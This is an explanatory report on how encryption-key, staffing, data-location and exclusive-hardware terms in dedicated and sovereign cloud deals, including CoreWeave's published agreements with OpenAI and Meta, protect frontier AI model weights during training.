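# Encryption keys, staff limits, data location and exclusive hardware in dedicated and sovereign cloud contracts, and what they secure for frontier AI training

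## What are key, staffing, location and exclusivity terms, and which cloud deals contain them?

Cloud computing means renting computers in someone else's building. The company that runs the machines, called the operator, normally puts many customers on the same hardware and maintains it with engineers who may live anywhere. Most customers have no reason to mind, but governments, banks and hospitals often do, so the large operators sell them two stricter kinds of service. A dedicated cloud is capacity, from single servers to a whole site, that the operator reserves for one customer. A sovereign cloud limits where the data is stored, who operates the machines and which country's law governs the service. The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, also do much of their training on rented machines, so they have to work out what such limits would be worth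 to them.

The word "sovereign" has no settled meaning, as Isik (2026), chief technologist for sovereign cloud at Amazon Web Services (AWS), acknowledges in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud*. He divides what customers ask for into data sovereignty and operational sovereignty. Data sovereignty concerns where data resides and which of the operator's staff can reach it. Operational sovereignty concerns whether the service survives a disruption, such as a severed connection to the operator's home country. The distinction matters because a cloud that keeps running through a political crisis can still expose its customers' data.

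### The four terms

An encryption-key term specifies who holds the keys. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If the cloud operator stores both the file and the key, encryption protects the file from outside thieves but not from the operator. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026) reports that Microsoft now lets customers keep their root keys in hardware they own and operate, or with a third party they trust.

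Staffing terms limit who may run the machines, based on employer, residence, citizenship or vetting. In the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, only EU residents working in the EU control day-to-day operations. These include data centre access, technical support and customer service, according to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*. AWS is gradually narrowing the rule to EU citizens.

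A location term, also called a data residency commitment, is the operator's promise to keep data in a named territory. Some location terms cover only storage, while stricter ones also cover processing. For its AI services in Europe, Microsoft commits to storing and processing EU customers' data exclusively in the EU, "except as otherwise directed by the customer".

Exclusivity means that no other customer's work runs on the hardware. AWS, for example, sells Dedicated Local Zones, which it manages and operates for the exclusive use of one customer in a location the customer chooses. This excludes other customers, who could otherwise try to spy through a shared machine or network, but it doesn't reduce the operator's access.

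### What a developer leaves in the building

Operators wrote these terms mostly for records such as tax files, patient histories and payments, but an AI developer needs to protect a trained model. The model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

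A frontier training run can last for months, and throughout it the weights sit in several places in the operator's building. The working copy is split across the memory of many processors, and pieces of it cross the network between machines. At intervals the training program also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state, so that a crash loses hours of work rather than weeks. Checkpoints go to storage, where old ones tend to pile up, and one from late in the run is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

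Model weights are harder to protect than a bank's records for two reasons. A developer cannot recall leaked weights the way a bank can reissue its cards. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Possible thieves range from amateurs to the most capable states, and RAND, a US research institute, divides that range into five security levels.

### Who can touch what

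A training cluster, the mass of linked servers on which a run takes place, has four layers. Different companies may hold each of them.

| Layer | What it controls | What its people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power, cooling, outer doors, guards | Walk in and carry off a drive; cut the power |
| Operator | Servers, chips, drives, cables and the built-in software (firmware) that starts them | Take out drives "for repair", tap a cable, alter the firmware |
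| Cloud software | The host operating system, the layer that divides machines among customers, storage, accounts, often the key service | Read a customer's memory or disks from underneath, unless the design prevents it |
| AI developer | Its own operating system, training code, data, weights and passwords | Read and copy everything |

The last row is easy to forget. None of the four terms touches a developer's own careless or disloyal employee.

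AWS separates its responsibilities from the customer's at the boundary between the third and fourth layers. It manages everything from the host operating system and virtualization software (which divides one machine among several customers) down to the physical security of the site, and customers are responsible for what they build on top. Other deals set the boundary elsewhere, and one company often provides several layers. When separate companies provide the layers, the developer may have a contract with only one of them. A limit on the operator's staff then does not apply to the landlord's guards unless the operator's lease includes the same limit.

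### The types of deal

Reserved bare metal is the simplest arrangement. The operator rents out whole servers without the virtualization layer, and the developer installs and controls the operating system. Oracle's OCI Supercluster, which connects bare-metal servers full of AI chips over a fast network, is a current example. The developer gets exclusive use of each server, but the operator's technicians still have physical access to the hardware. The developer would normally have to negotiate any limit on who those technicians are.

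A more isolated option is a zone or site built for a single customer, such as the AWS Dedicated Local Zone. Amazon (2026) lists it, together with AWS AI Factories and AWS Outposts, for customers who need more isolation than its European Sovereign Cloud provides. The installation can stand in the customer's own data centre, so the customer controls physical access while AWS runs the machines.

Government regions predate most cloud services now labelled sovereign. AWS uses "region" to mean a cluster of data centres in one geographical area, and AWS GovCloud (US) consists of regions that Amazon staffs with US citizens on US soil. These staffing and location terms are strict, but the standard package does not include exclusivity, since agencies and their contractors share the regions.

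The sovereign public cloud extends the idea to any customer who opens an account. Products in this category range from physically separate infrastructure to controls added to an existing public cloud. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud has no special sign-up requirements. AWS keeps it physically and logically separate from its other regions and runs it through German companies set up for the purpose. Microsoft builds its Sovereign Public Cloud on its global Azure infrastructure and adds controls such as European oversight of its engineers' remote logins. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* range includes a Data Boundary for the ordinary public cloud, which uses software policies to restrict where data goes and which region's personnel may have access, and lets customers keep their keys outside Google.

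In a partner-run national cloud, a local partner operates the software instead of the company that wrote it. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence and electronics group Thales, runs PREMI3NS on Google's technology. Only S3NS employees operate it, in data centres in France, and they quarantine and analyse each Google update before letting it in, according to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*. Google Cloud calls the underlying design Google Cloud Dedicated and offers it in Germany as a preview. It says the local partner has exclusive control of all the cryptographic roots of trust, the master secrets on which every other key and login depends. Google Cloud expects such a cloud to run for up to twelve months if the link to Google broke, while Amazon claims its European cloud could run indefinitely if cut off. Microsoft's counterparts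 are Bleu in France, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, and Delos Cloud in Germany, a subsidiary of SAP.

"Dedicated" in Google's product name can mislead. The hardware is separate from Google's public cloud, but the partner's customers share it. S3NS's customers include insurers, the power company EDF and Club Med. The key term can mislead in the same way, because the partner holds the master secrets. That may be exactly what a French ministry wants, but an AI developer is only trusting a different operator, which may or may not be better at keeping thieves out. Google markets the design for both training and running models, but none of the customers Thales names is a frontier developer.

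The last type is the disconnected private cloud, in which the customer, or a partner it picks, runs the operator's software on its own premises with no outside connection. Microsoft sells this as Azure Local. Google's equivalent is the air-gapped mode of Google Distributed Cloud, which Google says it cannot reach or shut down remotely. This arrangement settles most of the four terms, since the customer controls the building, the machines and the staff list. But these clouds are small. In late 2025 Microsoft raised the ceiling for Azure Local from 16 servers in a cluster to "hundreds", far below the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster. When Microsoft (2026) announced support for Nvidia's HGX B300 systems in November, it pitched them for AI agents and inference, the running of finished models. The option of moving an existing connected installation to a disconnected one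 was still in preview. Microsoft acknowledges that its private clouds offer the strongest sovereignty controls but fall short on cost, scalability and speed of innovation. Disconnected private clouds shut the vendor out more completely than any other type of deal, but for now they are poorly suited to the largest training runs.

### Promise, control and evidence

Sales material tends to group together promises, controls and evidence, though a deal can include any one of them without the others. Isik does this when he credits AWS with technical measures, operational controls and contractual protections that together give customers control over their data. A promise is a contract clause that gives the customer a legal claim if the operator breaks it. A control makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible, and may be a lock, a chip or a second person who has to approve a login. Evidence gives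 the customer, who can't see inside the building, reason to believe that the control exists and works.

Microsoft advertised external key management for its Sovereign Cloud before the feature was generally available. The company launched the product in June 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). For a time, its sales page listed External Key Management as a capability but marked it "coming soon". The feature was generally available by October 2026, when NDTV Profit reported on the expanded range. A customer who had chosen the product earlier because of that listing did not yet have a working control.

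For its European cloud, AWS offers a contractual promise, a technical control and supporting evidence, though they are not equally strong. The promise is a contract addendum that applies automatically to every account. The main control is the Nitro System, the specialised hardware and software beneath AWS's rented servers. According to AWS, it leaves the company's own staff no technical means of reading what a customer runs there. AWS has also written the Nitro controls into its general service terms, so a failure of the control might also be a breach of contract. The evidence is a report by NCC Group, a security consultancy that AWS engaged to review the architecture. NCC Group confirmed that Nitro, by design, has no mechanism for AWS staff to reach customers' content. The report is useful because it shows that the design is sound, but a developer would also want evidence that the machines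 running its training follow that design.

The second piece of evidence is an audit against the Sovereign Reference Framework, a list of criteria and controls that AWS wrote itself. On launch day Amazon called the framework "independently validated", but AWS's published answers to customers describe the audit as still under way. Those answers can't be older than the launch, because they mention an appointment made that same month. AWS may simply not have kept the two texts consistent. Either way, a customer should ask for the auditor's report rather than rely on the launch-day claim.

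French practice is tougher, mainly because the operator doesn't set the terms of its own assessment. The national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants cloud services a qualification called SecNumCloud. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, the agency examines who the administrators are and where they are based, whether they use isolated workstations, and which subcontractors the operator employs. The qualification expires, and keeping it requires an audit every year and a full review every three. An operator can lose it, which gives the qualification some weight as evidence. Even so, an annual audit shows how the operator generally behaves and is unlikely to reveal that somebody copied a checkpoint on a particular night.

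## What do the published contracts of frontier AI developers promise?

Sales pages describe what an operator offers to anyone who opens an account, but frontier developers negotiate their own terms, which both sides usually keep secret. Some of these contracts are public because US securities law requires listed companies to file their most important contracts with the regulator. CoreWeave, an American operator that rents out large clusters of AI chips, went public in March 2025 and has filed two contracts that name a frontier developer as the customer. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed on 7 and 8 May 2025, is for bare metal. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, covers a wider range of cloud services.

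Meta still buys computing under its 2023 contract with CoreWeave, which now governs some $35 billion of orders. Meta ordered up to $14.2 billion of capacity in September 2025, as Converge Digest reported, and committed about $21 billion more in March 2026, according to a CoreWeave filing that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. The 2025 order gives Meta access to Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025).

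The terms that apply to OpenAI are less clear. OpenAI signed a first contract worth nearly $12 billion before CoreWeave went public, and Fortune valued a follow-on order at up to $4 billion through 2029. One of CoreWeave's loan documents, also on Boardroom Alpha, cites a separate master agreement with OpenAI dated 7 March 2025, so some of OpenAI's machines may run under terms that differ from the May text.

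### What the filings leave out

A master agreement sets general rules for all later purchases. Order forms then specify the machines, prices and technical specifications, while exhibits cover details such as security and maintenance. If these documents conflict, OpenAI's agreement gives priority to the order form, then the exhibits, then the main text. Meta's also puts the order form first, but ranks the main text above the exhibits.

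The filings contain the main text of each agreement but only the titles of the exhibits. Readers of the OpenAI filing therefore see only the document that the other two override if they conflict. CoreWeave also redacted passages it considers immaterial and private, including deadlines and caps on liability. OpenAI probably had a say in what CoreWeave withheld, since section 6(d) requires OpenAI's consent before CoreWeave files the terms with the regulator.

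### Who may look at the weights

Neither agreement mentions model weights. CoreWeave and OpenAI use the term "Processed Customer Data" for anything someone uploads, creates, modifies or stores in OpenAI's environment, which includes checkpoints. Under section 4(a), CoreWeave may not access, intercept, use, share or disclose that data unless a law, a court or a regulator compels it to. Even then, it must give written notice first and help OpenAI seek a protective order, a court order that limits who sees the material.

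Section 4(a) has no exception for repairs, support or troubleshooting, but Section 4(d) licenses CoreWeave to store, transfer and reproduce the data to provide the service. An automatic backup would therefore be allowed. An engineer who opened the data out of curiosity would be in breach.

Despite its promise of notice, CoreWeave would presumably not tell OpenAI about an order that a court required it to keep secret. Section 4(a) requires notice without qualification, but section 6(d), which covers confidential information in general, requires it only where the law allows. Both companies are American, so secret orders could include demands under the US CLOUD Act for data that CoreWeave stores abroad.

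CoreWeave's promise to Meta is looser. Section 4(d) of their agreement lets CoreWeave access data where necessary to provide the services. Section 3(d) adds further purposes, such as investigating threats to CoreWeave's network, dealing with technical problems and answering support requests, but the clause is muddled. Read literally, it says CoreWeave may "access and disclose information to a governmental body" for every one of these purposes, which makes little sense for a support request. CoreWeave could argue that the clause gives it a general right of access for troubleshooting, and Meta could reply that it covers only government demands.

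The difference comes partly from the products. Meta can buy managed services, which CoreWeave's engineers may have to log in to when something breaks. CoreWeave has less reason to log in to OpenAI's bare-metal servers.

But CoreWeave's technicians still handle OpenAI's machines. Under section 2(c), they provide "smarthands" support (physical work on a customer's behalf) and repair computing and networking equipment. When a technician replaces a failed drive, the old drive may contain part of a checkpoint. Section 4(a) forbids the technician to read it, and section 6(a) extends confidentiality to whatever CoreWeave's staff learn by inspection or observation. The contract's main text adds no control to these promises that would make theft physically harder.

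### What exclusive hardware removes

Both agreements define "Reserved Instances" in the same words, as the exclusive use of an amount and type of compute configuration that an order form specifies. The value of exclusive use depends on the risks of sharing an ordinary cloud server, where several customers' programs run side by side and software keeps them apart. With virtual machines, each customer has its own operating system on top of the virtualization layer, or hypervisor. With containers, which are lighter, customers share the core of one operating system, which gives each program a restricted view of the machine. An error in the separating software can allow an escape, in which one customer's program breaks out and takes control of the whole server, including other customers' work. AI chips can increase this risk, because the software that connects a container to the chip often runs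 with high privileges on the server.

Customers who share a machine can also spy on each other without breaking out of their isolated environments. Programs on the same processor compete for its fast memory, so small delays in one program can sometimes reveal what another is doing. A chip's memory may still hold the previous program's data if nobody has cleared it.

Exclusive use removes these attacks for as long as the reservation lasts. Bare metal also removes the hypervisor, through which an operator could otherwise read a customer's memory. Lockwood, in published notes on CoreWeave's technology, describes its servers as bare metal and knows of no virtual machine service there. According to the same notes, CoreWeave gives customers access to its chips through Kubernetes, which distributes containers across many servers. Whoever administers Kubernetes can start programs on those servers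 and read the passwords it stores, so a developer would want to be the administrator or at least know who is.

The definition covers compute, but a training cluster also needs other systems, of which the management network is probably the most sensitive. These servers contain a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which works even when the main machine is off. The operator uses it to restart the server, view its screen remotely or install new firmware, and reaches all the controllers over a separate network. An intruder on that network could try to load altered firmware without first having to break out of an isolated environment. Firmware starts before the customer's operating system and can interfere with it.

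Storage is often shared too. CoreWeave runs its own storage cache, as Lockwood notes, and a developer's checkpoints on an operator's storage service may sit on the same drives as other customers' files, separated only by software. Technicians may also look after several customers' machines on one shift. Under section 1(e) of the OpenAI agreement, CoreWeave's systems include all the equipment that it, its affiliates and its subcontractors use to provide the service. The main text reserves only the compute in the order form for OpenAI alone. A developer that wants a separate management network or separate storage has to write that into the order form as well.

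Exclusivity applies only from its start date, so a previous customer could have left altered firmware on a server unless the operator checked and reinstalled the firmware before the next customer arrived. The risk is smaller in a newly built cluster that nobody has rented before, although parts will still be replaced. OpenAI has some protection when that happens. Section 2(b) allows CoreWeave to swap hardware for something equivalent only if the swap does not harm security, and a change to the technical specification needs OpenAI's written consent.

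### Who else works on the machines

CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval, which can be an email, before it subcontracts any "Core Aspect of the Services". Section 13(h) defines this broadly, as anything materially related to CoreWeave's performance of the contract. CoreWeave is as responsible for its subcontractors' conduct as for its own. The filing omits the names of the subcontractors OpenAI had approved by the time of signing.

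The clause has one large exemption, which lets CoreWeave subcontract to an affiliate without asking. An affiliate is any company that controls CoreWeave, that CoreWeave controls, or that has the same controlling owner, where control means more than half of the voting interests. CoreWeave could therefore buy a maintenance firm and put the firm's staff to work on OpenAI's cluster without OpenAI's approval. Meta's agreement is stricter. Section 8(d) requires approval before CoreWeave subcontracts any part of the services, with no exemption for affiliates.

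The landlord may be among the subcontractors. The OpenAI agreement's definition of a security incident includes unauthorised entry to subcontractors' facilities that have to do with OpenAI's confidential information, which suggests that some of the approved firms provide buildings. CoreWeave would have to report such an entry even if there were no sign that the intruder took anything. The definition does not cover entry to CoreWeave's own facilities, so the main text would require CoreWeave to tell OpenAI about an intruder there only if confidential information had been lost, misplaced, disclosed or accessed. Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to monitor for unauthorised entry but does not itself require CoreWeave to report it.

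### Stricter security costs extra

Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to protect the service at least as rigorously as it protects its own data, and to keep up with recognised standards for cloud vendors. The examples given are SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls, and ISO, presumably the international standard for managing information security. Many ordinary software companies meet both, and neither was designed to protect an asset that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to steal.

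This baseline also determines who is at fault. Section 4(b) makes OpenAI solely responsible for securing its own environment and data, except where CoreWeave's breach of the security standards causes the incident. If a very capable attacker stole OpenAI's model despite controls that fully met the standards, CoreWeave would not have breached this part of the contract.

If OpenAI wants more, section 4(g) treats this as a request for a new feature. Once the two sides have signed an order form, section 2(b) obliges CoreWeave to provide the feature unless it is technologically or commercially impracticable. The price is CoreWeave's cost plus a margin, which CoreWeave calculates much as it does for its other services. If CoreWeave declines and OpenAI disagrees, they have to meet within ten days to look for an alternative.

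OpenAI has something close to a right to buy better security at a price that CoreWeave cannot set freely. Meta may also request features, but CoreWeave decides whether to supply them. The word "commercially" weakens OpenAI's position. OpenAI might ask, for example, that only vetted citizens enter the server halls, and CoreWeave might reply that its landlord employs the guards and will not change them. The clause would then lead only to a meeting. Any improvement the two sides did agree on would go into an order form, and section 6(a) makes the terms of order forms confidential, so the public probably cannot read the strictest security terms that OpenAI has bought, if it has bought any.

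Section 4(b) recognises OpenAI's right to look for weaknesses itself by probing, scanning and trying to penetrate CoreWeave's systems, by passive or intrusive means. This is the most useful clause in the agreement for a customer that doubts CoreWeave's assurances about security, since a successful break-in by its own testers would prove that a weakness exists. OpenAI must promptly give the results to CoreWeave, and they become CoreWeave's confidential information, unless the system follows OpenAI's own specifications, in which case they are the confidential information of both companies. Any outage the testing causes does not count against CoreWeave's uptime record.

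Section 3(c) limits OpenAI's right to test by forbidding it to reverse engineer CoreWeave's systems, which checking firmware for hidden changes often involves. OpenAI's testers could try to break into a management controller but might need permission to reverse engineer its software. One of the redacted exceptions in section 3(c) may address this. The main text of Meta's contract contains no right to test, and neither contract's main text entitles the customer to send its own auditors into the data center.

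### The power to switch the machines off

An operator that can shut down a cluster during a months-long training run has leverage over its customer. CoreWeave gave up most of that leverage in its contract with OpenAI. Section 2(d) allows it to suspend the service when a legal order or a regulator's binding demand requires it, during agreed outages, and in events beyond its control such as war. Section 11(a) also allows suspension for unpaid bills. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or against the acceptable use policy, CoreWeave may not terminate the contract for that reason. Section 9(c) limits it to having OpenAI cover any resulting third-party claims.

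CoreWeave's contract with Meta lets it suspend the service at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance, or to protect the security of its own or its suppliers' network and hardware, and it owes Meta nothing for the interruption. The main text of its contract with OpenAI gives it no such power, and refers only to a provision in the security standards for suspension at the customer's request. If CoreWeave's engineers saw an intruder in the management network, they could cut off Meta's machines at once, but to cut off OpenAI's they would have to reach someone there who was willing to stop the run. Meta's terms are clearly worse for a customer worried about continuity, but may be better for one worried about theft.

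The two agreements also differ on several smaller points that affect who learns what about a training run:

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on use | CoreWeave may collect only what relates to its own performance, such as uptime and error rates, and never enough to reveal customer data | CoreWeave may monitor use and keep statistics for any internal purpose, if they contain no customer data and do not identify Meta |
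| Notice of a security incident | Without undue delay, with a blanked-out detail on timing; CoreWeave must preserve the evidence | Immediately, with a blanked-out deadline; CoreWeave may not speak publicly without Meta's approval unless the law requires it |
| Sale of the operator | Either side may transfer the whole contract in a merger; the text also refers to OpenAI's consent to a change of control | Transfers need consent; Meta may terminate if a direct competitor buys CoreWeave |
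| Changes to the service | OpenAI must consent to changes in technical specifications | CoreWeave must make reasonable efforts to give notice, and warrants that it will not materially reduce security |

The third row matters because a developer chooses an operator partly for its ownership, and a takeover can put a rival in charge of the staff who hold the keys to the halls. Meta secured a right to exit in that case. OpenAI's contract refers to its consent to a change of control, which it may not unreasonably withhold, but the preceding sentence is redacted, so readers cannot tell how strong OpenAI's position is.

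### When the hardware moves on

When a contract term ends, CoreWeave uses its older chips for inference, according to Lockwood, and the next user may be another customer. Section 10(d) of the OpenAI agreement requires CoreWeave to remove OpenAI's technology, configurations and confidential information from servers before it sells or transfers them. But this requirement is in the clause on termination by CoreWeave, which would apply if, for example, OpenAI had stopped paying. When an order expires, OpenAI has to rely on section 4(f), a short promise of "zero retention" that refers to the security standards for its content.

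If the contract specifies whether technicians overwrite or shred drives, and who signs for a drive that fails during a run, it does so in the exhibit. A failed drive probably goes back to the manufacturer under warranty unless otherwise agreed, and section 10(d) does not cover drives that leave this way. Replacing broken parts is routine in a large cluster, so more drives may leave the building under warranty during the contract than most people would expect.

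Under section 4(g) of its agreement with CoreWeave, Meta has to request deletion of its data, which it may do when the term expires or it closes its account. CoreWeave then deletes the data after a recovery period whose length the filing omits. Section 11(c), which lets CoreWeave resell Meta's reserved servers, does not itself require wiping them, but section 5(a) requires secure deletion once the service is complete.

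### Keys, staff and location

The two main contract texts explicitly include only one of the four terms, exclusive hardware. Neither has a clause on who holds the encryption keys, on the citizenship, residence or vetting of CoreWeave's staff, or on the country where the data must stay.

Meta's agreement comes closest to a promise about encryption keys. Section 5(a) obliges CoreWeave to run a security programme that includes encryption in storage and in transit, but does not specify who holds the keys. The main text of OpenAI's agreement does not mention encryption. The omission may be reasonable, because a customer that controls the operating system can encrypt its own files with its own keys without anyone's permission.

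CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta use the word "screening" only in the customers' obligations. OpenAI must use screening, where reasonable, to protect its account credentials, and Meta must also verify that the people it gives access to are trustworthy. CoreWeave promises OpenAI sufficiently experienced and skilled personnel, and promises Meta that anyone with authorised access to Meta's data has a duty of confidentiality. A customer that accepts duties to vet its own people would reasonably expect the operator's technicians to face something similar.

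An order form may well specify a site, since the capacity has to be in some building. Specifying a site is still a weaker commitment than data residency, because it fixes where the chips are without settling whether a backup copy may be stored elsewhere.

OpenAI and Meta may still have agreed to these terms. Each agreement has an exhibit called "Security Standards", where rules on keys and vetting would naturally go, and the order forms could add more. The filings are therefore poor evidence that frontier developers train under either weak or strong terms.

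Terms also vary from one customer to the next. In a clause of an earlier master agreement, published in its stock-market prospectus, CoreWeave promised an unnamed customer that it would cover third parties' claims over any security incident, except to the extent that the customer's side had caused it. The corresponding item in OpenAI's contract applies only to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of the security standards caused the incident, although other items in the same section, such as negligence, may fill the gap. CoreWeave would therefore have to show that the earlier customer was at fault, whereas OpenAI would have to prove CoreWeave's breach from records that CoreWeave keeps.

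### More layers, or fewer

Other operators have announced contracts of similar size but disclosed little about security. IREN (2025), a data centre company, agreed to supply Microsoft with Nvidia GB300 chips for five years at its campus in Childress, Texas, for about $9.7 billion. The capacity will arrive in stages across four data centres with a total load of about 200 megawatts, according to TechInformed's report on IREN's filing. There is no public information on who may physically access the machines.

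The deal matters for developers other than Microsoft. Microsoft is a cloud operator, and according to Fortune it was one of CoreWeave's two largest customers in 2024. A developer that rents from an operator that in turn rents from others could have its work run on a third firm's hardware, where the developer's contract terms would apply only if the operator had passed them on.

Under its contract with OpenAI, the AI chip designer Cerebras will also host the hardware, a role usually filled by a separate company. It will host 750 megawatts in stages through 2028, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026), an analysis of the company's stock-market filing, reports that the agreement is worth $20 billion and covers inference. Inference needs the weights just as training does, so finished models would sit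 on machines that one company both designs and hosts. This leaves OpenAI with fewer firms to trust, but without the check that a separate operator might provide on the chipmaker.

In July 2026 Anthropic leased a data centre directly from TeraWulf, a developer of AI sites, for 20 years and about $19 billion. The site, a former aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, will provide 401 megawatts for computing equipment, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. At several other TeraWulf sites the tenant is Fluidstack, an infrastructure company that can act as an intermediary between the landlord and the AI company whose models run there.

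It is not yet public who will run the servers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026) assumes that Anthropic will install the chips but says it is unclear which ones. If Anthropic runs its own equipment, it will control most of what the operator controls with a reserved instance, including the management network, the storage and what happens to broken drives. It could also choose the technicians. Exclusivity would cover the whole site rather than a single server, since Data Center Frontier places the campus among those that data center developers build for a single main customer.

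TeraWulf would still own the building and expects to operate the infrastructure, so its staff would be close to the power, the cooling and presumably the doors. The lease determines whether they may enter the server halls unaccompanied, but the published accounts deal with rent, power and construction. Anthropic would also have to recruit and vet the technicians, which it could otherwise leave to an operator, and any disloyal technician would be Anthropic's own employee. The first part of the site should open in the second half of 2027, and until then Anthropic has to train its models elsewhere.

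## What does a customer-held encryption key protect during training?

Any terms in CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta about who holds the encryption keys are in exhibits that the public cannot read. The largest cloud operators, however, publish detailed documentation of their key-management services. A customer who "holds the key" on such a service usually holds a wrapping key, which encrypts other keys. One of those other keys decrypts the files, and it stays on the operator's machines throughout the training run.

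### Two keys for one checkpoint

Cloud operators generally use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The storage system keeps the wrapped data key beside the encrypted file, and nobody can use it without unwrapping it. A data key is typically 32 bytes long, while a checkpoint can be terabytes in size, so the key service handles very little data per file. The wrapping key can stay inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without releasing it.

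When a developer creates an encrypted disk volume on AWS for its checkpoints, the storage service requests a data key from the key service and stores an encrypted copy of it with the volume's description, according to AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*. When the developer attaches the volume to a server, the key service decrypts the data key and sends it to the server's host machine, according to both that page and AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*. AWS encrypts the data key again in transit so that only one card in that host can read it. The card then holds the readable data key in volatile memory, which is erased when the power goes off, according to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*. Until someone detaches the volume, the card encrypts everything the training program writes to it and decrypts everything the program reads.

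The training program never handles a key. It writes readable weights and gets readable weights back, and so can any other program with enough privileges on the server. An intruder who takes over the server doesn't need to steal a key, because the card decrypts the checkpoint for whoever controls the machine. The encryption stops people who try to get the data without going through the server, such as a technician who pulls out a drive.

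### Who can use the wrapping key, and who can refuse

Operators sell several degrees of control over the wrapping key:

| Arrangement | Where the wrapping key is | Who can use it | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-managed key | Operator's key service | Operator's services, under the operator's rules | Operator |
| Customer-managed key | Operator's key service | Accounts and services that the customer's policy allows | Customer, through settings that the operator's systems enforce |
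| Imported key | Operator's key service, with the original at the customer's | As for a customer-managed key | Customer, who can also delete the operator's copy |
| Reserved module in the cloud | A hardware module in the operator's building that serves one customer | Operator's key service, through the customer's module | Customer, by disconnecting the module |
| External key management | A device outside the operator's cloud | Operator's key service, one request at a time | Customer, at its own device |

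With a customer-managed key, the customer decides who may use the key and can disable it, whereas an operator-managed key gives the customer no control over the operator. AWS's *Key stores* claims that nobody, including AWS employees, can retrieve a customer-managed key in readable form or use it without the customer's permission. The customer must trust that AWS's modules and the software around them work as AWS describes.

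To import a key, the customer generates it on its own equipment and uploads a copy to AWS. The customer can delete that copy immediately or set it to expire. Importing a key helps a company that has to prove to a regulator how it made the key. But while the copy is in the service, AWS's machines use it just as they would use a key they had generated.

With external key management, the cloud operator never holds the wrapping key. AWS's *External key stores* explains that every request to wrap or unwrap a data key passes through proxy software that the customer runs, and then to the customer's own key manager. The customer can apply its own rules to each request and keep its own log, which an intruder inside AWS would have no obvious way to alter. An unwrapping request when no job was due to start would be a warning. However, someone who reads a volume that is already attached makes no request,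 so the log does not record the access.

AWS encrypts the data key with its own key material before the customer's device adds a second layer, so neither side can decrypt it alone. The developer cannot decrypt the data key outside AWS, even with its own key. In a dispute, AWS could therefore withhold the checkpoints as effectively as the developer could.

Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* names Futurex, Thales and Utimaco as the hardware security module makers the company was working with on its version of the feature. heise online's *Sovereign by customer request* describes this version as an extension of Azure Managed HSM, which already let customers manage modules in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft advertises encryption under the customer's full control, but it points customers to a separate technology, confidential computing, for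 data in use.

AWS considers all its key storage options equally secure, and advises against external key stores unless a customer has an unchangeable requirement to keep its keys elsewhere. The claim of equal security is fair in one respect, since the readable data key ends up on the same card in the same host under every option. But the claim also depends on AWS's key service protecting keys from AWS's own staff, and customers who want an external key usually want to avoid relying on that.

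### Asking the operator for a reason

Google's Key Access Justifications service attaches a reason code to each request to use an enrolled key, and the customer's policy approves or refuses the request based on that code. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, Google's own key service normally enforces the policy, but with selected partners an external key manager does so instead. Customers can use the service only within Assured Workloads, Google's range of regulated configurations. Some of those configurations only log the reasons, and Google Cloud notes that its audit log entries cannot block anything.

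Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists twelve codes, with separate ones for the customer's own activity, troubleshooting by Google's staff, security reviews and legal demands, which could include orders under the US CLOUD Act. A developer could approve its own training jobs and refuse every legal demand. Google also uses modified versions of two codes for seven days after one of its administrators reset the customer's root account, or after an emergency operation touched the same project. An unexpected modified code would give a developer good reason to investigate.

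The vague codes cause the difficulty. When an internal fault prevents Google from generating a precise reason, it may send a catch-all code that covers both the customer's own work and support access by Google. Google recommends that customers allow this code, because refusing it could cause an outage. A developer that allows it might also let Google's support staff in, but refusing it may stop the developer's own training run. Two other codes mean that Google has no reason to give, one because of something like a bug and the other because a service in the chain does not fully support the feature.

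Google's systems also write the reasons, so the customer relies on Google's account of its own conduct. Google Cloud promises to protect the integrity of that account and claims it cannot decrypt stored data without the customer's approval. Even if that claim is true, it covers only stored data, because the service controls the step at which data passes from storage into use. Once a training server has opened a checkpoint, copying the weights from that server requires no further approval.

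### A theft that takes 27 minutes

How much a key helps during a theft depends on how fast the thief can copy the weights. The two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model (16 trillion bits) take just under 27 minutes to copy over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, and less than three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes the optimizer state, the running statistics that training uses to adjust each weight, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state.

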